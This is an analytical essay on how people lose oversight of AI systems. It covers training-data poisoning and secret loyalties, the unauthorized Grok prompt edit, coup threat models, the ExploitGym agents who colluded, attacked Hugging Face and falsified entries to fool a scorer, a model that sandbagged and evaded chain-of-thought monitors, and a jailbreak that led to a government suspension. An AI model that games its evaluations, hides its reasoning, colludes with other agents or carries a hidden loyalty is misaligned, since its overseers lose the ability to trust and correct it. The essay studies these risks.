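SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the corrupted update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. The intruders spied on only a small number of valuable targets among them. SolarWinds put that number at fewer than 100, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*, which counts nine federal agencies among the victims. Ignoring more than 99% of the customers they could have attacked presumably helped the intruders stay hidden.

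FireEye, a cybersecurity company and SolarWinds customer, detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, almost two years after the intruders had entered SolarWinds' networks. It then told SolarWinds that Orion was compromised. Few of the other customers were in the business of finding intruders, as FireEye was. GAO reviewed 23 federal agencies that year and found that none had fully adopted the recommended practices for managing risks from suppliers, according to its *Cybersecurity* (2021).

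Removing the corrupted software didn't necessarily remove the intruders, who could have created other ways into a network while they were inside it. More than a year after the discovery, GAO warned that the intruders might still have hidden access to some networks, according to SC Magazine's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange*. Some agencies had also kept too few records for investigators to establish what had happened.

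Large attacks can also hit software that each organization runs separately. In March 2021 Microsoft reported that intruders were exploiting flaws in Exchange Server, the version of its mail system that organizations run themselves. The White House blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security. But the intruders had to break into each organization's server, whereas SolarWinds' customers installed the corrupted code themselves. Orion's customers had a copy of the update that investigators could take apart, but users of a hosted chatbot never receive the model, so they can examine only its answers.

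### Corrupting a model through what it reads

An attacker may be able to corrupt a language model without breaking into the company that makes it. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of public text, and anyone can put text on the web. Planting text to teach a model something harmful is called data poisoning.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to corrupt language models of every size tested. In this joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, researchers trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make it produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A hundred documents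 were too few, but 250 worked even for the largest models, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training text, which for a large model would be an impractical amount.

This result is surprising but narrow. Gibberish is of little use to an attacker, because anyone who sees it knows that something is wrong. Anthropic cautioned that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to instil. Banerjee and Aarne therefore go further than the evidence when they cite the study as suggesting that a few documents can poison models "of any size". Souly and colleagues also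 didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor.

Anthropic points out that getting text into a company's training data may be harder for an attacker than producing enough documents. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the text before the defender inspects it. That advantage helps little unless the defender inspects the data and has some idea what to look for.

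Banerjee and Aarne report one case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code collections, and DeepSeek's R1 model learned from it in a way that let users bypass the model's safety limits. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote.

Later research has looked at how easily people could find a model's hidden loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small, freely available models to favour a particular politician in certain circumstances and behave normally otherwise. They then audited the models only by questioning them and studying their replies. Auditors who didn't know which politician the model favoured found nothing with any of five standard methods. When they did know, the most successful method exposed the loyalty in only 17% of attempts on the model where it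 worked best.

An auditor who doesn't know who the politician is has many possibilities to test. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each possible beneficiary in each set of circumstances, with perhaps 20 conversations for each pair. With 100 candidates and 100 sets of circumstances, that would take 200,000 conversations, and the auditor might still have left the right person off the list.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of the data for suspicious content. Even where poisoned examples were rarest, one of the three samples it rated most suspicious was poisoned, which would be enough to start an investigation. The samples were small, though, and the researchers warn that an attacker might be able to design poisoned data that looks innocent. They didn't try methods that examine a model's internal workings. Earlier researchers had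 found some planted backdoors this way, but it isn't known whether such methods would work on a model trained to evade them.

If data checks do work much better than outside questioning, the operator is in the best position to find a hidden loyalty, because it has the training data. This helps if an outsider or a junior employee is responsible, but if the operator's leaders are responsible, they control the best evidence.

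### The instruction that changed Grok

The quickest way to change what a chatbot tells everyone is to edit its standing instructions, known as the system prompt. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the prompt for Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Whatever users asked about, Grok then began telling them about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory.

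The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok answered a user's question about a picture of a dog with a long reply about the killing of white farmers, and did the same with a question about a baseball player's performance. When users complained that its answers were off-topic, Grok apologized and then returned to the subject of South Africa. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document the pattern, and other news outlets soon reproduced it. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the fault lasted several hours and that users detected it because the replies had nothing to do with their questions.

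xAI restored the earlier prompt and blamed an unauthorized change that broke its policies. Whoever made it had got round the company's normal review of prompt changes, and xAI didn't name the person (Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* notes both points). The company promised to stop employees editing the prompt without review, to publish its prompts, and to have a team watching Grok's answers day and night. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI had given a similar explanation in February, after Grok briefly censored certain sources. Those sources accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI had blamed a former OpenAI employee for that change.

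If a company publishes the prompt its chatbot actually uses, outsiders can check part of what shapes the chatbot's answers, but not changes to the model itself. The Decoder reports that in tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation, even though the prompt hadn't changed, according to xAI. When someone asked xAI to be open about its other ways of steering Grok, xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point". Grok's own account of its instructions isn't a reliable check either, because it could have been made up.

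The edit was easy to notice because it was clumsy. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot which of two equally good pension funds to choose. An unaltered chatbot would recommend each fund half the time, but somebody adjusts this one to recommend fund A 52% of the time. The change sends an extra 20,000 people to fund A, yet each person sees a sensible answer to their question. An auditor would need to ask about 5,000 times to have a good chance of telling 52% from 50%, and would first have to suspect a bias toward fund A. Even a team reading Grok's replies day and night could miss a change like this, because no single answer would be wrong.

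### AI that is secretly loyal to a few people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this kind of corruption could help a small group take over a country. Davidson works at Forethought, an institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. His interview with Daniel Filan for AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), begins with how people stage coups without AI, which helps explain why AI might matter.

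A person who wants to seize power normally needs soldiers to follow illegal orders, officials to keep the government running, and technicians to keep the electricity on. Any of them can refuse or warn others. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that if AI systems did most of this work, whoever controlled the systems could do without these people. They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys only him. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that governments and armies later adopt. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and break into computers better than anyone who opposed them.

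An AI system secretly loyal to a group of plotters would do the most damage if it were centrally managed, because its many customers would all be installing the plotters' agent. If it also helped to build later systems, it might pass its loyalty on to them.

This argument assumes that the plotters can access the right systems. Corrupting a popular chatbot isn't enough, because a coup also needs control of weapons, communications or the machinery of government. In 2026 the Pentagon had copies of Claude that Anthropic could not alter remotely, so a later decision by the company to change the model would not by itself have affected them. But a loyalty already in the model at delivery would have been in those copies too. The Pentagon also moved most of its classified work to other companies' models in about six months, so plotters relying on one model could have lost their access before they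 were ready.

The plotters also need to keep the plot secret, which gets harder as more people know about it. If each person who knows independently has a 5% chance of revealing it, a plot known to 50 people has only about an 8% chance of staying secret, while one known to three has about an 86% chance. Davidson and his colleagues' argument depends heavily on AI doing the work that would otherwise require the other 47 people. Real conspirators don't act independently, since one person's doubts can encourage another's and fear can keep a whole group quiet. Even if all three stay silent, an auditor may discover the plot or someone may notice a suspicious log.

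It isn't clear that anyone could build a secret loyalty good enough for a coup. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts loyalties from narrow to broad by whether the model waits for a fixed trigger or relies on its own reading of the situation, and whether it takes a preset action or chooses what to do. The agenda says early work has shown that narrow versions are feasible, but leaves open whether current methods can produce broad ones. Lamerton and Roger's models showed their loyalty in about 70% of test conversations designed to bring it out, and less reliably in some other tests. That might be enough to sway some voters, but anyone planning a coup would want a much more reliable loyalty and couldn't rehearse much without risking discovery.

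A 2026 position paper for a machine-learning conference, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, argues that researchers should work on the problem of secretly loyal AIs before any exist. It mentions a leading model, already in public use, that consistently looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The example shows that a model can reach the public while deferring to one person in a way most users wouldn't expect. It doesn't prove that somebody installed a loyalty, because a model could pick up a habit like this without anyone planning it.

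Another reply from 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, argues that some routes to a coup became more plausible after Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model the company considered too dangerous to release publicly. Its reason is that fewer people would now be needed to cause targeted disruption. That seems right about disruption, but three people who can black out a capital city still have to get its police, tax officials and soldiers to obey them. AI could replace those workers only if the country had already handed their jobs to it, or did so very quickly after the coup. So the danger from a small group depends on how much the country relies on AI and whether it has kept enough people who could refuse orders.

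A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *AI-enabled coups* argues that an attempted coup would make it easier for AI systems with goals of their own to take power, because the plotters would have to rely on the systems and could hardly ask other people to check them. The plotters would have the same problem as the auditors, with fewer people to help and much less time. A model that passed all their loyalty tests might still be working for someone else or pursuing its own goals.

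## When systems do what people cannot match or monitor

People can lose oversight of a system even if nobody has tampered with it. The system may act faster than they can respond, produce more than they can read, do work they can't judge, or reach decisions through reasoning they can't see. Hiring more reviewers works well when there is too much to read, because twice as many people can read about twice as much. It helps far less in the other cases, so an organization that treats every gap in oversight as a staffing problem may pay for many reviewers and gain little control.

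### Speed and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it didn't plan to release, could break into computer systems. In the tests, called ExploitGym, each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting a known flaw in a practice program. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them.

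Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, and found they could leave messages for one another. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, later investigated with Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They were looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

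Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. It connected the activity with Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

Seventy thousand messages in five days is about ten a minute. Five people reading at once, at half a minute per message, could just about have kept up, so with enough shifts OpenAI could have read everything. But on Saturday 11 July, an agent found a first way in early in the morning, and by the afternoon agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. In those few hours, somebody would have had to pick out the plan from thousands of cryptic notes, understand it, and get permission to stop the tests. Extra readers would have helped to find the plan,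 but probably not much with understanding it or getting permission. Wiener's 1960 warning that criticism of a fast machine may come too late to matter applies well to that Saturday.

The attack on Hugging Face was too fast for people, but OpenAI had about two weeks after an alarm in June to prevent it, and better judgement might have been enough. Agents had already used a message board without permission in May, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised the alarm, which responders traced to agents that were leaving each other messages during an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They shut it down and made repairs, and testing resumed two days later. The people in charge of incident response hadn't grasped what the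 messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

METR concluded that the agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they expected it to help the group's cheating and were inclined to help their peers. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained entries the agents had falsified. The falsified entries it noticed were obvious small tests, meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but METR couldn't rule out having missed subtler ones.

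The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the research model that had done most of the damage. Their agreement with the company also excluded any assessment of whether its safeguards worked or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Their findings are therefore strong evidence of what the agents did that week but do little to establish how likely it is to happen again.

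### Volume and review coverage

When the trouble is sheer volume, a simple ratio describes it:

review coverage = amount people can review ÷ amount produced

Suppose ten engineers can each review 50 changes to a program per week, and their colleagues write 500, so all of them get reviewed. If AI helps those colleagues write 1,000 changes a week, the reviewers can cover only half, and it would take ten more reviewers to cover the rest. Coverage would also look complete if the original ten each reviewed 100 changes a week, but every change would get half as much attention.

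*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening at a mid-sized software company, using data on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked developers to double their output within a year by using AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI seems to account for a good part of this increase, but not all. The researchers' main estimate is that it raised a given developer's output by about half.

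The number of developers grew too, so the company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before, yet the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. If each reviewer had handled only as many as before, coverage would have dropped to just under half its earlier level (1.5 ÷ 3.1 = 0.48). The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

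On those figures, for every 11 changes that went through without human review before, about 99 later did. People were also doing more real reviewing, with about 65 changes getting a written comment for every 39 that did before. Reviewers were falling behind despite doing more work.

Quality doesn't seem to have suffered, at least in the short term. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to fix a bug in the same body of code than to add a feature there. Reviewers also still checked AI's work. Changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to approve than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

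One explanation is that much of the old human review had added little. Even before the target, reviewers were approving about half of all changes without comment. Another is that the harm is slow to appear, as when code gradually becomes harder to maintain. He and colleagues had no data on defects or breakdowns and say they can't rule out a loss of quality. Developers can only undo mistakes that somebody has noticed, so the rate would also stay flat if new mistakes were going unseen. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code, conditions in which AI was likely to do well.

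The pattern may be common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations, mostly AI developers. People typically reviewed a smaller share of the changes that showed traces of AI than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap vanished when every contributor counted equally, however many changes they made. This suggests that a few prolific contributors caused the gap, and that reviewers were struggling with the amount of code more than trusting AI.

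More reviewers would help at a company like this one. But it would need about twice as many to bring each reviewer's workload back to its early 2025 level, and paying them would use up some of the savings from AI.

### Work that reviewers cannot judge

Adding reviewers helps only if each can tell good work from bad better than chance. Suppose 101 reviewers vote independently on whether a piece of work is sound. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the work is so far beyond them that each is only guessing, the majority will be right half the time, the same as a single reviewer. If the work is wrong but looks convincing, and each has only a 40% chance of noticing, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, so a bigger panel is less reliable than a smaller one.

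Even professional testers now have trouble measuring the strongest models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had. A test needs tasks that some models fail. To build one with tasks that take three weeks, someone has to find people able to do them, pay them for the three weeks, and decide what counts as a right answer.

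This shows a limit of one set of tests, and METR could add harder tasks. People may also still be able to judge a model's work on a particular job, because a solution is sometimes much easier to check than to find. But an operator that can't measure what its model can do will find it hard to decide how closely to watch it.

### Reasoning that reviewers cannot see

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers call this text the chain of thought and have come to rely on it, because a model about to cheat often writes that it plans to. METR could explain why agents attacked Hugging Face largely because it could read about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning.

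A model's chain of thought is useful for monitoring only as long as the model puts the important parts of its reasoning there. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on the model's release day in September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got acts of sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. Passages from the fuller system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, call the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and say it appears at most output lengths.

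The news site Forkast reports that control over the model's own chain of thought rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra, and presents this as an improvement. Being able to steer a model's reasoning may be useful, but a model that can control what it writes in its chain of thought can also write reasoning that reassures whoever reads it.

Some of OpenAI's findings were reassuring. It saw no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text, so the model may be able to conceal only tasks simple enough to do without writing much down. Astra evaded monitors mostly when testers told it to. It was also less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules in OpenAI's tests, and it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks.

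The drop in flags is hard to interpret, though, because it can also mean that the monitor is missing more, as with the doctors who skimmed their letters. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would also raise fewer flags if the chain of thought merely revealed less. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Adding reviewers barely helps here, because if the sentence that would reveal the problem isn't on the page, a hundred careful readers will miss it just as one would.

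The problem could get worse as companies change how they build models. Astra uses a design called a looped transformer, which passes information through the same parts of the model repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before it produces any text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors taking the design further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

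OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter in November 2026, so the September findings no longer describe its newest model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the released ones and very hard to control in internal tests. They claimed that some of these models hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a "cover story" for the monitors.

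These claims are anonymous and include no measurements, and people who talk to a reporter about a danger are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. The claims are consistent with the direction of OpenAI's published results. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face attack had already shown this, since the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI never meant to release. Outside researchers also can't test an internal model unless the company gives them access.

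### Using AI to check AI

The usual proposal is to have AI systems do the checking. OpenAI now runs automatic monitors whenever customers use Astra with tools, and admits that this takes a lot of computing power. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI already reviews more code than people do.

An AI monitor handles speed and volume well. It can read ten messages a minute through a Saturday night, and it can halt an agent without waiting for a manager if its operator allows it. It can also help check difficult work if it is good enough at the task. It has no special access to reasoning that a model hasn't written down, although developers are working on methods for examining a model's internal workings.

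The investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied on this kind of help. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI to have AI agents go through it. METR called those agents "often-unreliable". The agents found 96 transcripts with falsified entries but missed other falsification, including that by the agent that had started the message board. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

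A checker is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes and the checker would normally catch 90% of them, leaving 10. If the checker would have made 40 of those 100 mistakes itself, it will miss all 40 and a tenth of the other 60, for a total of 46. Using another supplier's model as the checker may not solve this, because models from different companies also share mistakes.

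In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues measured how much models' mistakes overlap, after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that models acting as judges favoured models that resembled them, and that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, AI checkers will become less independent as people come to rely on them more. But Goel and colleagues also found that a strong model learned more from a weaker one's labels when the two differed in what they knew, so a checker can contribute something even if it is less capable than the model it checks.

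Some of the best experimental evidence that checking can work comes from debates between AI models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues gave two models a story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. The judges couldn't read the story. People who judged a debate chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help, and weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. So judges can learn the truth from models that know more than they do, even when one of the models is arguing for a falsehood. However, the debaters could support their claims with quotations that a program checked against the story. The judges also lacked information rather than ability, and a debate about physics may be much harder to judge for someone who couldn't understand the subject even with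 all the documents.

OpenAI offers more practical evidence in its technical report on the attack, where it argues that the automatic guardrails in its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly and at length. But it is the company's own judgement, made after the event, when it knew what to look for, and the guardrails weren't running in the tests. The claim also concerns models that did little to hide their intentions from people.

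### Checking the result without following the work

People don't always need to follow a system's work if they can test the result. The clearest success is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with an unreleased version of Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof is 17 million lines long, and at ten seconds a line, a person would need about 26 years of full-time work to read it.

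The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later, as described in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran it through several independent proof checkers, which are ordinary programs with no AI in them. Two of the checkers come with mathematical proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. This is a much better guarantee than one language model's opinion of another. The verifiers also had to check that the theorem Claude had proved was the Riemann hypothesis, since a correct proof of a slightly different statement would not have settled it. Mathematicians can check the statement in far less time than it would take to read the proof.

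The checkers also worked from an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code. A correct proof can still come in a file that damages the computer that opens it. They could verify the theorem, but not everything else Claude might have done while producing the proof.

Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without really knowing why. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was delighted but found this "slightly unsatisfying", and pointed out that nobody yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge himself said that Claude had gone beyond his command of some of the mathematics. People may catch up in time. Until then, they can use the theorem safely but will probably need Claude's help to judge what else the proof's method could prove.

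Very little other work can be tested this well. No program can prove that a discharge letter gives the right dose for a particular patient, though a program can reject a dose that would be dangerous for anyone. A pension fund's results take decades to arrive, and by then the saver can't go back and choose another fund. In such cases people can check only part of the result, or can check it only too late for the check to be much use.

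Judging a system by its results also gives it an incentive to deceive the evaluator. Within four hours, the ExploitGym agents had found a general way to produce the hidden data without solving their tasks, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. But they believed the scorer would also inspect how they had obtained the data, so they attacked Hugging Face to learn how to evade that inspection. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such an inspection. The scorer checked only the answer, so the agents could have submitted the data on the first evening, and anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the models were very good at the test.

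## Why holding the off switch may not be enough

An operator that notices a possible fault in its system should weigh the danger of the fault against the harm that stopping the system would cause. Dependence increases that harm without making the fault any less dangerous, so people who would readily have stopped a system in its first month may be unwilling to stop it in its tenth year.

### When stopping is worth the cost

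A simple rule compares the danger with the cost:

stop if p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the system will cause serious harm if it keeps running, H is the size of that harm, and C is the cost of stopping it. If there is a 2% chance of a harm of 1,000 units, the expected loss is 20. If the customers have another system ready and stopping costs only 5, the operator should stop. Suppose that a few years later the customers no longer have a backup, so stopping would cost 50. Keeping the faulty system running now appears better than stopping it, although the expected loss from the fault is still 20.

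Equivalently, stopping is worthwhile when p is greater than C ÷ H. With a cost of 5, this threshold is 0.5%, and with a cost of 50 it is 5%. The danger must therefore be ten times as likely before stopping makes sense for the dependent customers. If they no longer check the system, they are also less likely to find out how probable the danger is.

Leaving the system on may be the less harmful choice at that point. The customers made their mistake earlier, when they gave up their fallback without counting what it was worth. If they had kept it, they would stop the system and lose 5, but now they carry on and lose 20 on average, so the fallback was worth 15 each time a fault like this appeared.

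The answer can also depend on how many years the operator considers. If the 2% is a yearly risk that nobody can fix, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is about 18%, and the expected loss is more than 180. Paying 50 once to leave for good is then worthwhile. But an operator that decides each January by comparing that year's expected loss of 20 with the 50 it would pay to leave will never leave.

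In practice, nobody knows that the probability is 2%. There might be an 80% chance that the fault is harmless and a 20% chance that it is serious, with a serious fault causing the disaster one time in ten. The overall probability is still 2%, so with a stopping cost of 50, the operator would still carry on under the rule, at an expected loss of 20. But if the operator could first find out which kind of fault it has, it would stop only when the fault was serious, at an average cost of 10. A brief pause to investigate is therefore worthwhile if it settles the question and costs less than 10. A customer who can't manage without the system for even a few days may lose this option too.

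The risk of irreversible harm is another reason to stop early. An operator that stops a system needlessly can usually restart it later, but it can't undo permanent harm caused by waiting too long. People also sensibly pay more than their expected loss to insure their houses against fire, because a fire could ruin them. But stopping a system can also do permanent harm, for instance in an intensive care ward. And the mere possibility of an irreversible disaster can't justify stopping regardless of the consequences, because somebody can imagine such a disaster for almost any system.

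Even a correct decision to stop a system will usually look like an overreaction. If the chance of harm was 2%, then 49 times out of 50 nothing would have happened anyway. The person who gave the order will have caused a visible disruption, and nobody will be able to show that it prevented a disaster.

All this assumes that the switch works. Sienicki and Sienicki note that staying in operation could help a system achieve some other goal, depending on the system and its constraints. If the switch works only half the time, it prevents only half the expected loss, so the danger has to be twice as great to justify using it than if it always worked.

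### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its newest model three days after release. In *The week that changed AI*, Nolan (2026) describes this as the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

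Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On the Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but added that the hacking abilities of other companies' models worried him too.

On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw Fable 5 as a threat. According to the Reuters report in Insider.gr's *Amazon*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused both options. Both accounts could be true, since Amodei may have refused a demand that came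 without warning.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The government treats giving a controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone. Amazon, whose researchers had found the jailbreak, had to cut off its cloud customers' access to the models in every region, according to its notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

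Some supporters of export controls were puzzled by an order that applied to allies as well as adversaries. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* reports that Jimmy Goodrich, who studies export control policy at the University of California, called the order "not well thought-out" and said it even banned Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research.

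Most users could use another model that evening because Anthropic's other models kept running. New conversations switched to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, according to the newsletter Claude Marketplaces. Programs that specified Fable 5 by name got an error message until somebody edited them. Netlify, a web hosting company, warned customers that requests to Fable 5 through its service were failing. It marked the incident as resolved two days later, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026), although Fable 5 stayed off for another two weeks.

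Opus 4.8, the fallback for Fable 5, was not completely dependable. It had 42 minutes of increased errors on 17 June, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), and several Claude models had trouble on 23 June. Nobody has shown that displaced Fable 5 users caused either problem. But Anthropic operated both models, so anyone who relied on Opus 4.8 as a backup was still exposed to Anthropic's faults.

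### Anthropic's objection and the model's return

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. The letter gave no details of the danger, and the company had received only spoken evidence. That evidence concerned a prompt asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that the same standard would stop nearly every developer from releasing new models.

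Later tests strengthened this objection. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that every model the company tried could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and models from two other companies. If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used one of the others the same night. The stopping rule should therefore count only the harm that stopping would prevent towards p × H. If Fable 5 raised the chance of a serious attack from 2% to 2.1%, withdrawing it would prevent 1 unit of expected harm, not 21.

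The government might reply that one jailbreak suggests there are others, and that Fable 5 was built on a model with far greater hacking abilities than Haiku. On 12 June, officials couldn't be sure that the next jailbreak would be as harmless as this one. That would have justified a short pause to investigate, which is more or less what happened, though 90 minutes was hardly enough time for Anthropic to make its case. Companies and officials also had interests at stake. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and the administration was already in a dispute with it over the Pentagon's use of Claude.

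On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and the model was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before, and blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovConWire. No law had required Anthropic to get approval before releasing the model.

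Anthropic then proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, so that companies and governments can agree on when to act. It would consider how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still takes, and how easily others could discover the jailbreak. The Amazon jailbreak would have scored low on the first criterion, if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale measures only danger, but a government deciding whether to stop a model also needs to know what its users would lose.

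### A three-day-old model and a ten-year-old one

The suspension shows that a government can stop a frontier model within hours, and that users can cope if the model is new and there is a decent substitute. This model had existed for only three days, so nobody had reorganized a hospital or dismissed staff because of it. Everyone who used it had been using something else the week before, and in most cases that was still available.

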